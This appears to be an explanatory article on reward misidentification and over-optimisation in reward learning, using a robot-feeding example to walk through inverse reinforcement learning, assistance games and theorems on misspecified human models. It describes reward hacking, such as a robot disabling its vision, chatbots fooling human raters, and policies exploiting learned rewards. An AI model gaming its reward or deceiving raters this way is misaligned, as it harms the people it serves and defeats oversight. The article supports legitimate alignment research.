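# Reward misidentification and over-optimisation: why optimising a slightly wrong inferred reward leads to unsafe behaviour

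## Inferring what a person wants and acting on it

Reward misidentification and over-optimisation are two ways a machine can fail when it acts on an estimate of what a person wants. In reward misidentification, the machine learns a scoring rule that predicts the person's choices well but produces bad behaviour when the machine maximises the score. In over-optimisation, the scoring rule is roughly correct, but the machine maximises the score so far that outcomes start to get worse for the person. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

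### States, policies and rewards

*Assistive Gym* (2019), a physics simulator for care robots, includes a task in which a robot arm must bring a spoonful of food, simulated as small spheres, to the mouth of a patient in a chair. At any moment the world is in some state (where the arm, the food and the patient's head are), and the robot takes an action, such as a small movement of its joints. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. *PrefCLM* (2024), which used the feeding task in a user study, lists the terms of the simulator's reward. The robot gains points when food reaches the mouth and loses points for keeping the spoon far from the mouth, moving fast, pressing hard, spilling food on the patient and sending food into the mouth at speed.

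A policy's return is the total reward it collects, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a mouthful worth 4 points that arrives at the third step adds 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 to the return. When outcomes depend on chance, the robot maximises the expected return.

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the person would want them scored. The robot has no access to this function, but it can estimate it from the person's behaviour, choices or ratings. This estimate is the inferred reward. A proxy reward is any reward that a machine optimises in place of the true one, whether the machine inferred it or a designer wrote it down.

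Suppose a patient's true reward is 4 points for a mouthful, minus 1.5 for a spill and 0.1 for each second of waiting, ignoring discounting. The robot can feed carefully, which takes ten seconds and spills nothing, or hastily, which takes five seconds and spills once. Careful feeding has a true return of 4 − 1 = 3, and hasty feeding has a true return of 4 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2. Now suppose the inferred reward is correct except that it omits the spill penalty. Under that reward, careful feeding still scores 3 but hasty feeding scores 3.5, so the robot feeds hastily. The patient gets 2 instead of 3, and this one-point difference is the regret, which is the true reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one.

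### Why researchers turned to inference

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is to write it by hand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways this can go wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. First, the designer may leave something out. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could break. Second, there may be an easy way to earn the reward that nobody intended, a problem usually called reward hacking. For example, if the robot earns reward when it sees no mess in the office, it can switch off its own vision.

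A designer who has thought of every term still has to weigh the terms against one another. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave driving as a task where it is hard to write down how the aims trade off. The patient in the example would have the same difficulty. Few people could say that one spill is as bad as fifteen seconds of waiting, but most could show how they like to eat or say which of two attempts they preferred.

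### From demonstrations and comparisons to a reward

Inference from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, described it as the reverse of planning, which starts from a reward and produces a course of action.

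Inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good. Less trivially, a nurse who feeds a patient slowly and cleanly may be trying to avoid spills or to avoid frightening the patient, and an observer cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone.

People also make mistakes, and an algorithm that took every action as perfect would draw false conclusions from each slip. So most methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. This is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule. If a person picks from a set of options and R(c) is the return of option c, then

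P(person picks c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one rule covers many kinds of evidence, provided that the robot has the right set of options. When a person compares two recordings, the set has two members. When a person demonstrates a task, it contains every trajectory (a whole course of states and actions) that the person could have demonstrated. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen between that and letting it carry on, which is informative too.

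The rule is a human model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour follows from the reward they have in mind. One justification, from Jeon and colleagues, is that it makes the fewest assumptions about a person beyond their settling for a nearly optimal choice on average. But it treats people's mistakes as random error, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise cannot explain all the ways people fail to act optimally. Researchers still use the rule, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adapts it to people who are still finding out what they like.

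With two options and β = 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose the patient watches a recording of careful feeding (true return 3) and one of hasty feeding (true return 2). With β = 1, the model predicts that the patient prefers the careful one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. A more reliable patient, with β = 3, would prefer it about 95 per cent of the time.

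Inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the reward from the patient's choices. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on two candidate rewards: the true one, and one that ignores spills. Under the second, hasty feeding scores half a point higher, and the patient would pick careful feeding only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent under the true reward. If the patient picks careful feeding, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the true reward from 50 per cent to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), or about 66 per cent. If the patient had instead made ten such choices and picked careful feeding in seven, the probability would be 89 per cent.

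Real systems fit a neural network instead of weighing two candidates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. The researchers adjusted the network until its predicted probabilities matched the answers as closely as possible, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that a contractor answered at random. Meanwhile, a policy trained on the network's current reward and supplied new clips for comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough to learn most of the tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots, also learns a reward from people's judgements and then optimises it. A model can take the person's place. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language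 model, which takes in images as well as text, labels the attempts of a simulated robot arm, and the reward still comes from Bradley–Terry or its extension to longer lists.

A reward fitted in this way has no absolute scale. Adding 100 to the return of both recordings leaves every prediction the same, because only the difference enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against reading the raw score as a measure of value. It recommends checking whether the model predicts comparisons it has not seen, whether its probabilities are well calibrated, and what behaviour it leads to. A model can predict unseen comparisons well and still lead to unwanted behaviour, which is reward misidentification.

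### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the person supplies data and the machine draws conclusions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning this way. The first is that a robot that copies the reward of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot optimise the person's reward on the person's behalf. The deeper flaw is that the method assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, whereas people who know that a robot is learning from them will explain things, exaggerate and show it where the spare coffee is.

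Their remedy was to make the person a second player. An assistance game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the next state follows from the current one and both actions, a discount factor, and a reward function with unknown parameters θ. For the feeding robot, θ would be the three weights 4, 1.5 and 0.1. Chance draws θ at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. Both then receive the same reward at every step, so both have reason to maximise

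J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with office supplies. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A person who thinks only of the present makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as plain expert behaviour concludes that θ is somewhere below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. Making one of each instead gives up 0.02 at first but teaches the robot better, and it then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

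Inferring a reward once and then optimising it is a special case of an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the robot will learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ given what it has observed. If the interaction continues, a robot in an assistance game can still gain from asking a question, waiting, or treating a correction as evidence about θ, whereas a robot that has fixed its inferred reward gains nothing from these. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) also point out in *AssistanceZero* that a chatbot that learns from ratings can do well by fooling the raters, but an assistant in an assistance game is scored only by the true reward.

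The assistant still has to infer θ from what the person does, though, and for that it needs a human model, which may be wrong. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. They measure success by a form of regret that compares the pair's reward with the reward the best pair of policies in hindsight would have received.

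### The claim that slight errors are catastrophic

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) propose an assistant that tries to increase the influence of the person's actions on what happens next, instead of inferring a reward. They argue for this partly by warning that, in the usual approach, "slightly misspecified reward functions can lead to catastrophic outcomes". A misspecified reward is one that does not match the true reward, and by catastrophic they mean that the assistant behaves in directly harmful ways.

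They cite three studies, some more relevant to the claim than others. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) fits closely because it inferred rewards from comparisons and one of its tasks involved a feeding robot. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used rewards that people had written by hand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) did much the same in four of its test environments, none of which involved learning from human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses these environments and describes one in which a program doses insulin for a simulated diabetic. The proxy reward counts the cost of insulin and hospital visits, while the true reward measures the risk to health.

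The warning combines two claims. The first is that inferring a reward from human behaviour produces one that is somewhat wrong, and the second is that optimisation turns such an error into harm. Evidence from hand-written rewards can support the second claim, since an optimiser works the same way wherever its reward came from. It has almost no bearing on the first, because designers forget terms, whereas a learning algorithm gets wrong whatever its data or its model of the human leaves open. These two kinds of error may differ in size and in how easily they can be exploited.

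The first statement also does not entail the second. If the feeding robot set the penalty for a spill at 1 instead of 1.5, its reward would be wrong, but careful feeding would still score 3 against 2.5 for hasty feeding, so the robot would still feed the patient carefully. It would switch to hasty feeding only if the penalty fell below 0.5. All three studies also concern machines that optimise a fixed proxy. They do not cover an assistant that stays uncertain about θ and keeps learning from the person.

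## How wrong assumptions about the person distort the inferred reward

Observing more of a person's behaviour brings a robot's estimate of the reward closer to the truth if its model of the person is right, but can make the robot more confident in a false reward if the model is wrong. No such model is exactly right, since people overlook options, misjudge what their actions will do and grow impatient. Researchers disagree about whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one.

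### What a correct model leaves open

Even a perfect model of the person would leave some ambiguity about the reward. Multiplying the patient's points for mouthfuls, spills and waiting by any positive number gives a reward that ranks every way of feeding in the same order.

A less obvious change with the same property is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

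R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the action a and s′ is the state after it. The robot now collects γΦ(s′) when it enters a state and pays Φ(s) when it moves on. Over a whole course of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because the positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. Only the value of the starting state remains, and the robot cannot change where it started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, and no policy overtakes another.

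When an action's outcome is random, the rewards for its possible outcomes can also change without affecting the behaviour of a robot that maximises expected return, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. For example, if a quick push of the spoon spills food half the time, a reward of 1 whatever happens has the same average as a reward of 3 for a clean push and −1 for a spill.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution over chance outcomes turns one into the other. A robot with a correct Boltzmann-rational model and unlimited data can be wrong about the reward only in these ways, so it would rank every policy as the person does. A robot that assumes perfect optimality learns which actions are best, but very little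 about how the person would rank the others.

The ambiguity is guaranteed to be harmless only in the setting where the robot learned the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that two rewards that are equivalent in that setting may recommend different behaviour if the robot moves to a place where actions have different effects, or plans with a different discount factor. The robot cannot tell from the person's original behaviour which one to prefer.

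### Why the robot cannot learn the human model from behaviour alone

A robot cannot remove the danger of a wrong human model by learning the model from behaviour along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

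For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, a trivial planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. So a nurse's careful feeding is compatible with every possible reward unless the robot observing it assumes something about how nurses plan. Without such an assumption, whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward compatible with the nurse's behaviour under which the robot's regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward.

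This alone is not very surprising, because learning from data always requires some assumption. The usual one is that simpler explanations are more likely, but the paper's main result is that this assumption does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A nurse who dislikes spills and plans sensibly behaves exactly like one who loves spills but plans to minimise reward, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. The program for the second nurse needs little more than two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish between them.

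The same thing happens in the Boltzmann rule, where the probability of choosing an option depends on exp(β·R). Reversing the signs of both β and R leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers assume β is positive to rule out the reading in which the person favours low-reward options. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data.

Other absurd explanations are probably simpler than the true one. One is that the nurse has no preferences and follows a fixed routine. Another is that the nurse always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the nurse does and 0 for anything else. Each needs only a description of the nurse's policy and a few more lines of code. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter. A robot that accepted the first explanation would conclude that nothing matters to the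 nurse, while one that accepted the second would treat every slip as intended.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and support this with evidence about human bias. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to quantify every such bias. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that across cultures, within a culture and even with their own earlier answers. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, so the results hold only for languages that are reasonable in the sense that they can express operations such as negation briefly.

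People regularly work out one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think a small set of these assumptions might be sufficient with enough data. In practice, a designer supplies them by choosing a human model. Attempts to learn more of the model from data have had limited success. Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues that learned people's biases and rewards in separate steps and met serious practical difficulties.

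### Options the person never considered

To interpret a person's choice, the robot must assume what other options the person had. This assumption is easy to overlook because the options seem to be a plain fact about the situation. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the robot gets them wrong. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap and dull but contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

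Suppose the robot considers two possible tastes. A shopper who wants value gets a reward of 2 from the cheap pack and 0 from the flashy one, and a shopper who likes packaging gets the reverse. The robot starts with even odds and assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. If both packs were in view, a packaging-lover would buy the flashy one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88 per cent, and a value-seeker would buy it with probability 12 per cent. After one purchase of the flashy pack, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief in the wrong taste from 50 to 88 per cent. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so after three purchases in total the robot is 99.8 per cent sure.

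If the robot had known that the shopper considered only the flashy pack, it would have learned nothing from the purchase. The shopper would be certain to buy that pack with either taste, so the robot's belief would stay at 50 per cent however many packs the shopper bought. Repeated purchases make the robot's error worse because the shopper overlooks the cheap pack every time, while the robot treats each purchase as an independent rejection of it.

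Freedman and colleagues then used simulations to test different kinds of mistake about the choice set. They built four 20-by-20 grids with lava in some squares and a goal in the bottom right corner. The reward was a weighted sum of lava, reaching the goal and time spent. Of the three weights, they gave the robot only the one on the goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot updated its beliefs about the other weights in two separate ways, once assuming the person's real set of routes and once assuming a wrong one. They planned a route from each set of beliefs and scored both routes with the true reward.

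Their measure of regret is the difference between the two scores. It compares the robot's route with the one it would have chosen had it known the person's real options, not with the best possible route, so regret can be negative when the mistake happens to help. They left out cases in which the person picks a route that the robot thought impossible, since the robot would then notice that something was wrong and could fall back on safe behaviour. The table gives the average regret over 24 cases for each kind of mistake. "The best option" means the best route in either set.

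| The robot's assumed set of options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real set | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the real set | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping with it | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the real set | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping with it | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's route enough to matter. The damage came from a few cases, one of which had a regret of 24.7. In the worst kind of case, the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad, but the robot assumes that several better routes were also available and that the person chose the worst of them all. If the chosen route is long and crosses a lot of lava, the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava, which is the opposite of the truth. The peanut purchase is similar,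 because the shopper had only one option, and it was the worse of the two that the robot assumed were available.

The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets. Whatever the robot loses by assuming the first set when the second is real, it gains by assuming the second when the first is real. When both mix-ups are equally likely, the average regret is zero. This result holds only on average, and it does not cover the shopper, who would have chosen differently after noticing the cheap pack.

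Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets of routes are unrealistic, so they also tested a bias that real people might have. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and considered only routes that finished there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The best route the person considered was long and crossed lava. From this single demonstration, the robot inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

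Their tentative advice is to assume that people have many options, because the worst row in the table requires the person to have options that the robot left out. This protects only partly, because a robot can also assume too many options, as it did when it wrongly assumed that the shopper had seen the cheap pack. A robot can make a related mistake about goals, when its list of possible goals omits the one the person has.

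### When small errors in the human model stay small

A robot that overlooks one of the two options in a choice set has made a large error. Better psychology might remove errors of that size and leave only small ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether the inferred reward would then be accurate. They argue that if even tiny errors in the human model can ruin the inference, the whole approach is in doubt, because nobody will ever have a perfect model.

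They assume that the robot picks the reward parameters θ under which its human model makes the observed behaviour most likely. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where P(a) is the probability that the real person takes action a and Q(a) is the probability under the model. If a patient prefers careful feeding 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, D is about 0.002. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

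The first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any human model, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still have a true reward far from the one the robot infers. The squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ. This error does not require unusual demonstrations, since each action in them is the one this person was most likely to take.

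Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 0, low numbers give the highest reward, and if θ is near 1, high numbers do. The person's θ is near 0, but they wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this quirk hardly affects the overall probabilities. But if the robot's only observation is a choice of exactly 1, it infers that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person would have to overvalue exactly the action that the robot happens to see, while almost identical actions remain improbable.

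Their second theorem is good news, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Fix an action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The condition requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, for both the person and the model. Each action then points to one region of θ, and the likelihood has a single clear peak. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) · D,

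where D is now averaged over the states that the person visits. With c = 0.1 and D = 0.002, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the error in the human model halves this limit, so better models of people would bring more accurate rewards.

It is unclear how often people satisfy the condition. Roughly, it means that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become attractive again as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But planning over several steps can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees the person go up then has two separate ranges of θ that could explain the move, and a small error in its model of the person could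 make it infer the wrong one.

They also worked out what the theorem implies for two familiar biases: false beliefs about what actions do, and impatience. If the person discounts with γ* and the robot assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. This is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the denominator becomes very small when both factors are close to 1. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit on D is 400. The real divergence is probably far lower, but the formula alone gives no reassurance in such a case.

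The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a closer "waypoint" worth 1. Every move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. The robot had to infer how much the goal was worth, and the simulated person either underestimated the chance of going astray or was too impatient. In both cases the error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the robot had to infer the pad's position. The simulated pilot either misjudged how strongly the engines push or had not finished learning the game.

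Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were near-perfect pilots inferred the wrong position for the landing pad. As the researchers blended the imitation policy into the robot's model of the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily, and a small error in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

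This is evidence that ordinary human mistakes need not behave like the adversarial ones. But in every test the robot had to infer only one number and already knew everything else about the reward. The blended models also moved in a straight line towards the truth, whereas a psychologist improving a model of human behaviour does not know the truth and may introduce one bias while fixing another. The tests measured the error in the inferred number, not what a robot would do if it optimised the result. Hong and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, pointing out that some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards, so nobody can put an upper limit on the loss without knowing where the robot will act.

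### When small errors have no safe limit

Skalse and Abate (2023) aimed more generally to describe every error in the human model that a robot can tolerate. Some of their results are reassuring. Suppose a robot assumes Boltzmann choice, and the real person follows some other rule but still takes the best action more often than any other in every state. With unlimited data, the robot will infer a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The shopper who never sees the cheap pack fails this test, but many fallible people would pass it. A robot that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance for any error.

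An error in β does even less harm. If the patient's β is 3 and the robot assumes 1, the robot explains the patient's consistency by inferring rewards three times too large, such as 12 for a mouthful instead of 4. This changes only the scale, so the robot still ranks all policies correctly. The result requires unlimited data and a robot that is free to rescale the reward. In the peanut example, the utilities were fixed at 2 and 0, and a robot that assumed β = 3 would have been 99.8 per cent sure of the wrong taste after one purchase instead of three.

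If the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics (how the world responds to actions), it may not recover exactly the right best policies. Skalse and Abate at first presumed that a small error would at least give a similar ranking of policies. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that nothing guarantees this. They used a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is about the distance between two rewards picked at random.

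The result for the discount factor follows from potential shaping. Suppose the robot interprets the patient's behaviour with a discount factor γ₁. It then cannot tell a reward R from the same reward with a shaping term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added, because both predict the same behaviour. Now suppose the patient's real discount factor is γ₂, and the robot uses γ₂ when it acts. Writing γ₁ as γ₂ + (γ₁ − γ₂), the shaping terms add up to

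Σ γ₂ᵗ [γ₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁).

The first part is the harmless constant from before. The second part depends on which states the robot visits, so it can change which policy is best.

Let γ₁ be 0.99 and γ₂ be 0.98, and let Φ be 1,000 when the spoon is resting against the patient's cheek and 0 in every other state. The leftover part is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that the spoon stays there. The shaped reward adds 990 when the robot moves the spoon to the cheek, then subtracts 10 for each step it remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future penalties add up to exactly 990 and cancel the initial reward. With 0.98, later penalties count for less and add up to only 490, which leaves a net gain of 500. Even a robot that could deliver a mouthful worth 4 at every step forever would collect only 200. The robot therefore holds the spoon against the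 patient's cheek indefinitely, and it could not have detected the problem from the patient's behaviour.

A smaller error in the discount factor does not help, because a larger Φ makes up for it. If the two factors differ by 0.0001, a Φ of 100,000 again pays 10 a step. A limit on the size of rewards does help, however. If neither the original nor the shaped reward can exceed R_max in size, Φ can be at most 2R_max / (1 − γ₁), and the leftover part can add at most

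2·R_max·|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

to a policy's return. Apart from the number of actions, this is the same expression as in the bound that Hong and colleagues gave for impatience. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and rewards of at most 1, it comes to 100, which is twice the most that any policy could earn. With factors of 0.99 and 0.9899, it is only about 2, against a maximum of 99. So once rewards have a limit, this particular distortion does shrink in proportion to the error in the discount factor, though it can still swamp the preferences of someone who cares only slightly how things turn out.

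Errors about the dynamics cause problems because different rewards can have the same average over an action's chance outcomes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid where an agent can move in four directions. When the grid is slippery, an attempt to move right takes the agent straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward might give 1 for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. For moves to the left, both rewards have the same values with the signs reversed. Both rewards average 1 for an attempt to move right on the slippery grid, so a person would behave the same way there under either. On a dry grid, where every move goes where the agent intends, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. If the person thinks the grid is slippery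 and the robot knows it is dry, the robot cannot tell from the person's behaviour which way they would want it to go. The same problem arises even when their beliefs differ only slightly, or only about one action in one state.

The third result concerns small errors in the person's policy, which could arise from an unmodelled quirk or too few observations. Here too there is no guarantee, under any human model in which small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. For example, if a patient values careful feeding just 0.01 more than hasty feeding, the Boltzmann rule predicts that they will choose careful feeding 50.25 per cent of the time. If they instead preferred hasty feeding by the same 0.01, the figure would be 49.75 per cent. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore turn the inferred reward into its exact opposite.

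This result is less alarming than the other two, because an almost indifferent patient loses almost nothing if the robot gets the order backwards. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores the scale of a reward, so the mistake counts as total. They concede that rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but show that requiring a minimum size is not enough to remove the problem. A reward can contain large numbers that come almost entirely from shaping, and a person with such a reward is still almost indifferent between policies.

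### What separates the two positions

These theorems are consistent with each other. Both groups proved that a small error in the human model can ruin the inference, but they disagree about which further assumptions are reasonable. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the person's behaviour best, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Ambiguity is central for Skalse and Abate, since the spoon against the cheek appears only because many rewards fit equally well. They object that real tasks almost never have a unique best-fitting reward, that two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. They repeated these objections in their longer paper of November 2024.

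Their own results cover only the worst case, a limitation they state openly. A guarantee fails if the robot could confuse a single pair of rewards, even if it would infer nearly the right reward for almost every person it met. The results also allow the reward to be any function of states and actions. They note in the 2023 paper that a narrower set of candidate rewards can remove the problem. For example, if the person cares about only one event, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the narrower set has to contain the true reward, and a designer may not know whether it does.

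For the feeding robot, the choice of candidate rewards matters more than the size of the error in the discount factor. If the robot infers only three weights, for mouthfuls, spills and waiting, it cannot infer a reward for resting the spoon on the patient's cheek, because no setting of the weights expresses one. It also cannot learn about anything else the patient values. The tests by Hong and colleagues, where small errors stayed small, used a similar setup. If the robot instead trains a large neural network on raw states, the network can represent shaping terms of almost any form, so a reward for resting the spoon on the cheek is no longer ruled out. Whether training would produce such a reward is an empirical question that depends on what kinds of function the network tends to learn.

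The experiments so far favour improving human models. In 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with a range of biases known from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, the simulations showed that a wrong human model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the model improved. Hong and colleagues report that the same work also showed that a robot that knows which bias a person has can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational expert.

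## How a learned reward comes to depend on the wrong features

A neural network trained on a person's choices may predict them from a feature that merely accompanies what the person cares about. Suppose every careful feeding that a patient sees involves a white spoon, and every hasty one a blue spoon. A network that rewards white spoons will predict all the patient's choices correctly, but a robot that maximises this reward will pick up a white spoon and may still feed the patient hastily. Researchers call the spoon's colour a spurious feature and the network's mistake causal confusion. Unlike the errors in the previous section, this one can occur even when the robot's model of the person is right and the person never makes a mistake.

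### Accurate predictions, bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* was the first systematic study of this problem in reward learning. In it, Tien and colleagues defined reward misidentification and demonstrated it in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. The other two tasks, both from Assistive Gym, are the feeding task and one in which a robot must scratch an itch on a person's arm.

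Tien and colleagues treated the reward function written by each simulator's designers as the true reward. They trained an expert policy on it, then ran the expert while replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This produced 324 trajectories of very mixed quality. Comparing each trajectory with every other gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. In each pair, a simulated person preferred the trajectory with the higher true return.

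Tien and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to learn a reward from these preferences using the Bradley–Terry model. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy for a million steps on the learned reward alone. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs. Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 pairs, drawn from 60 unseen trajectories, that the learned reward ranked correctly.

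| | Reaching | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
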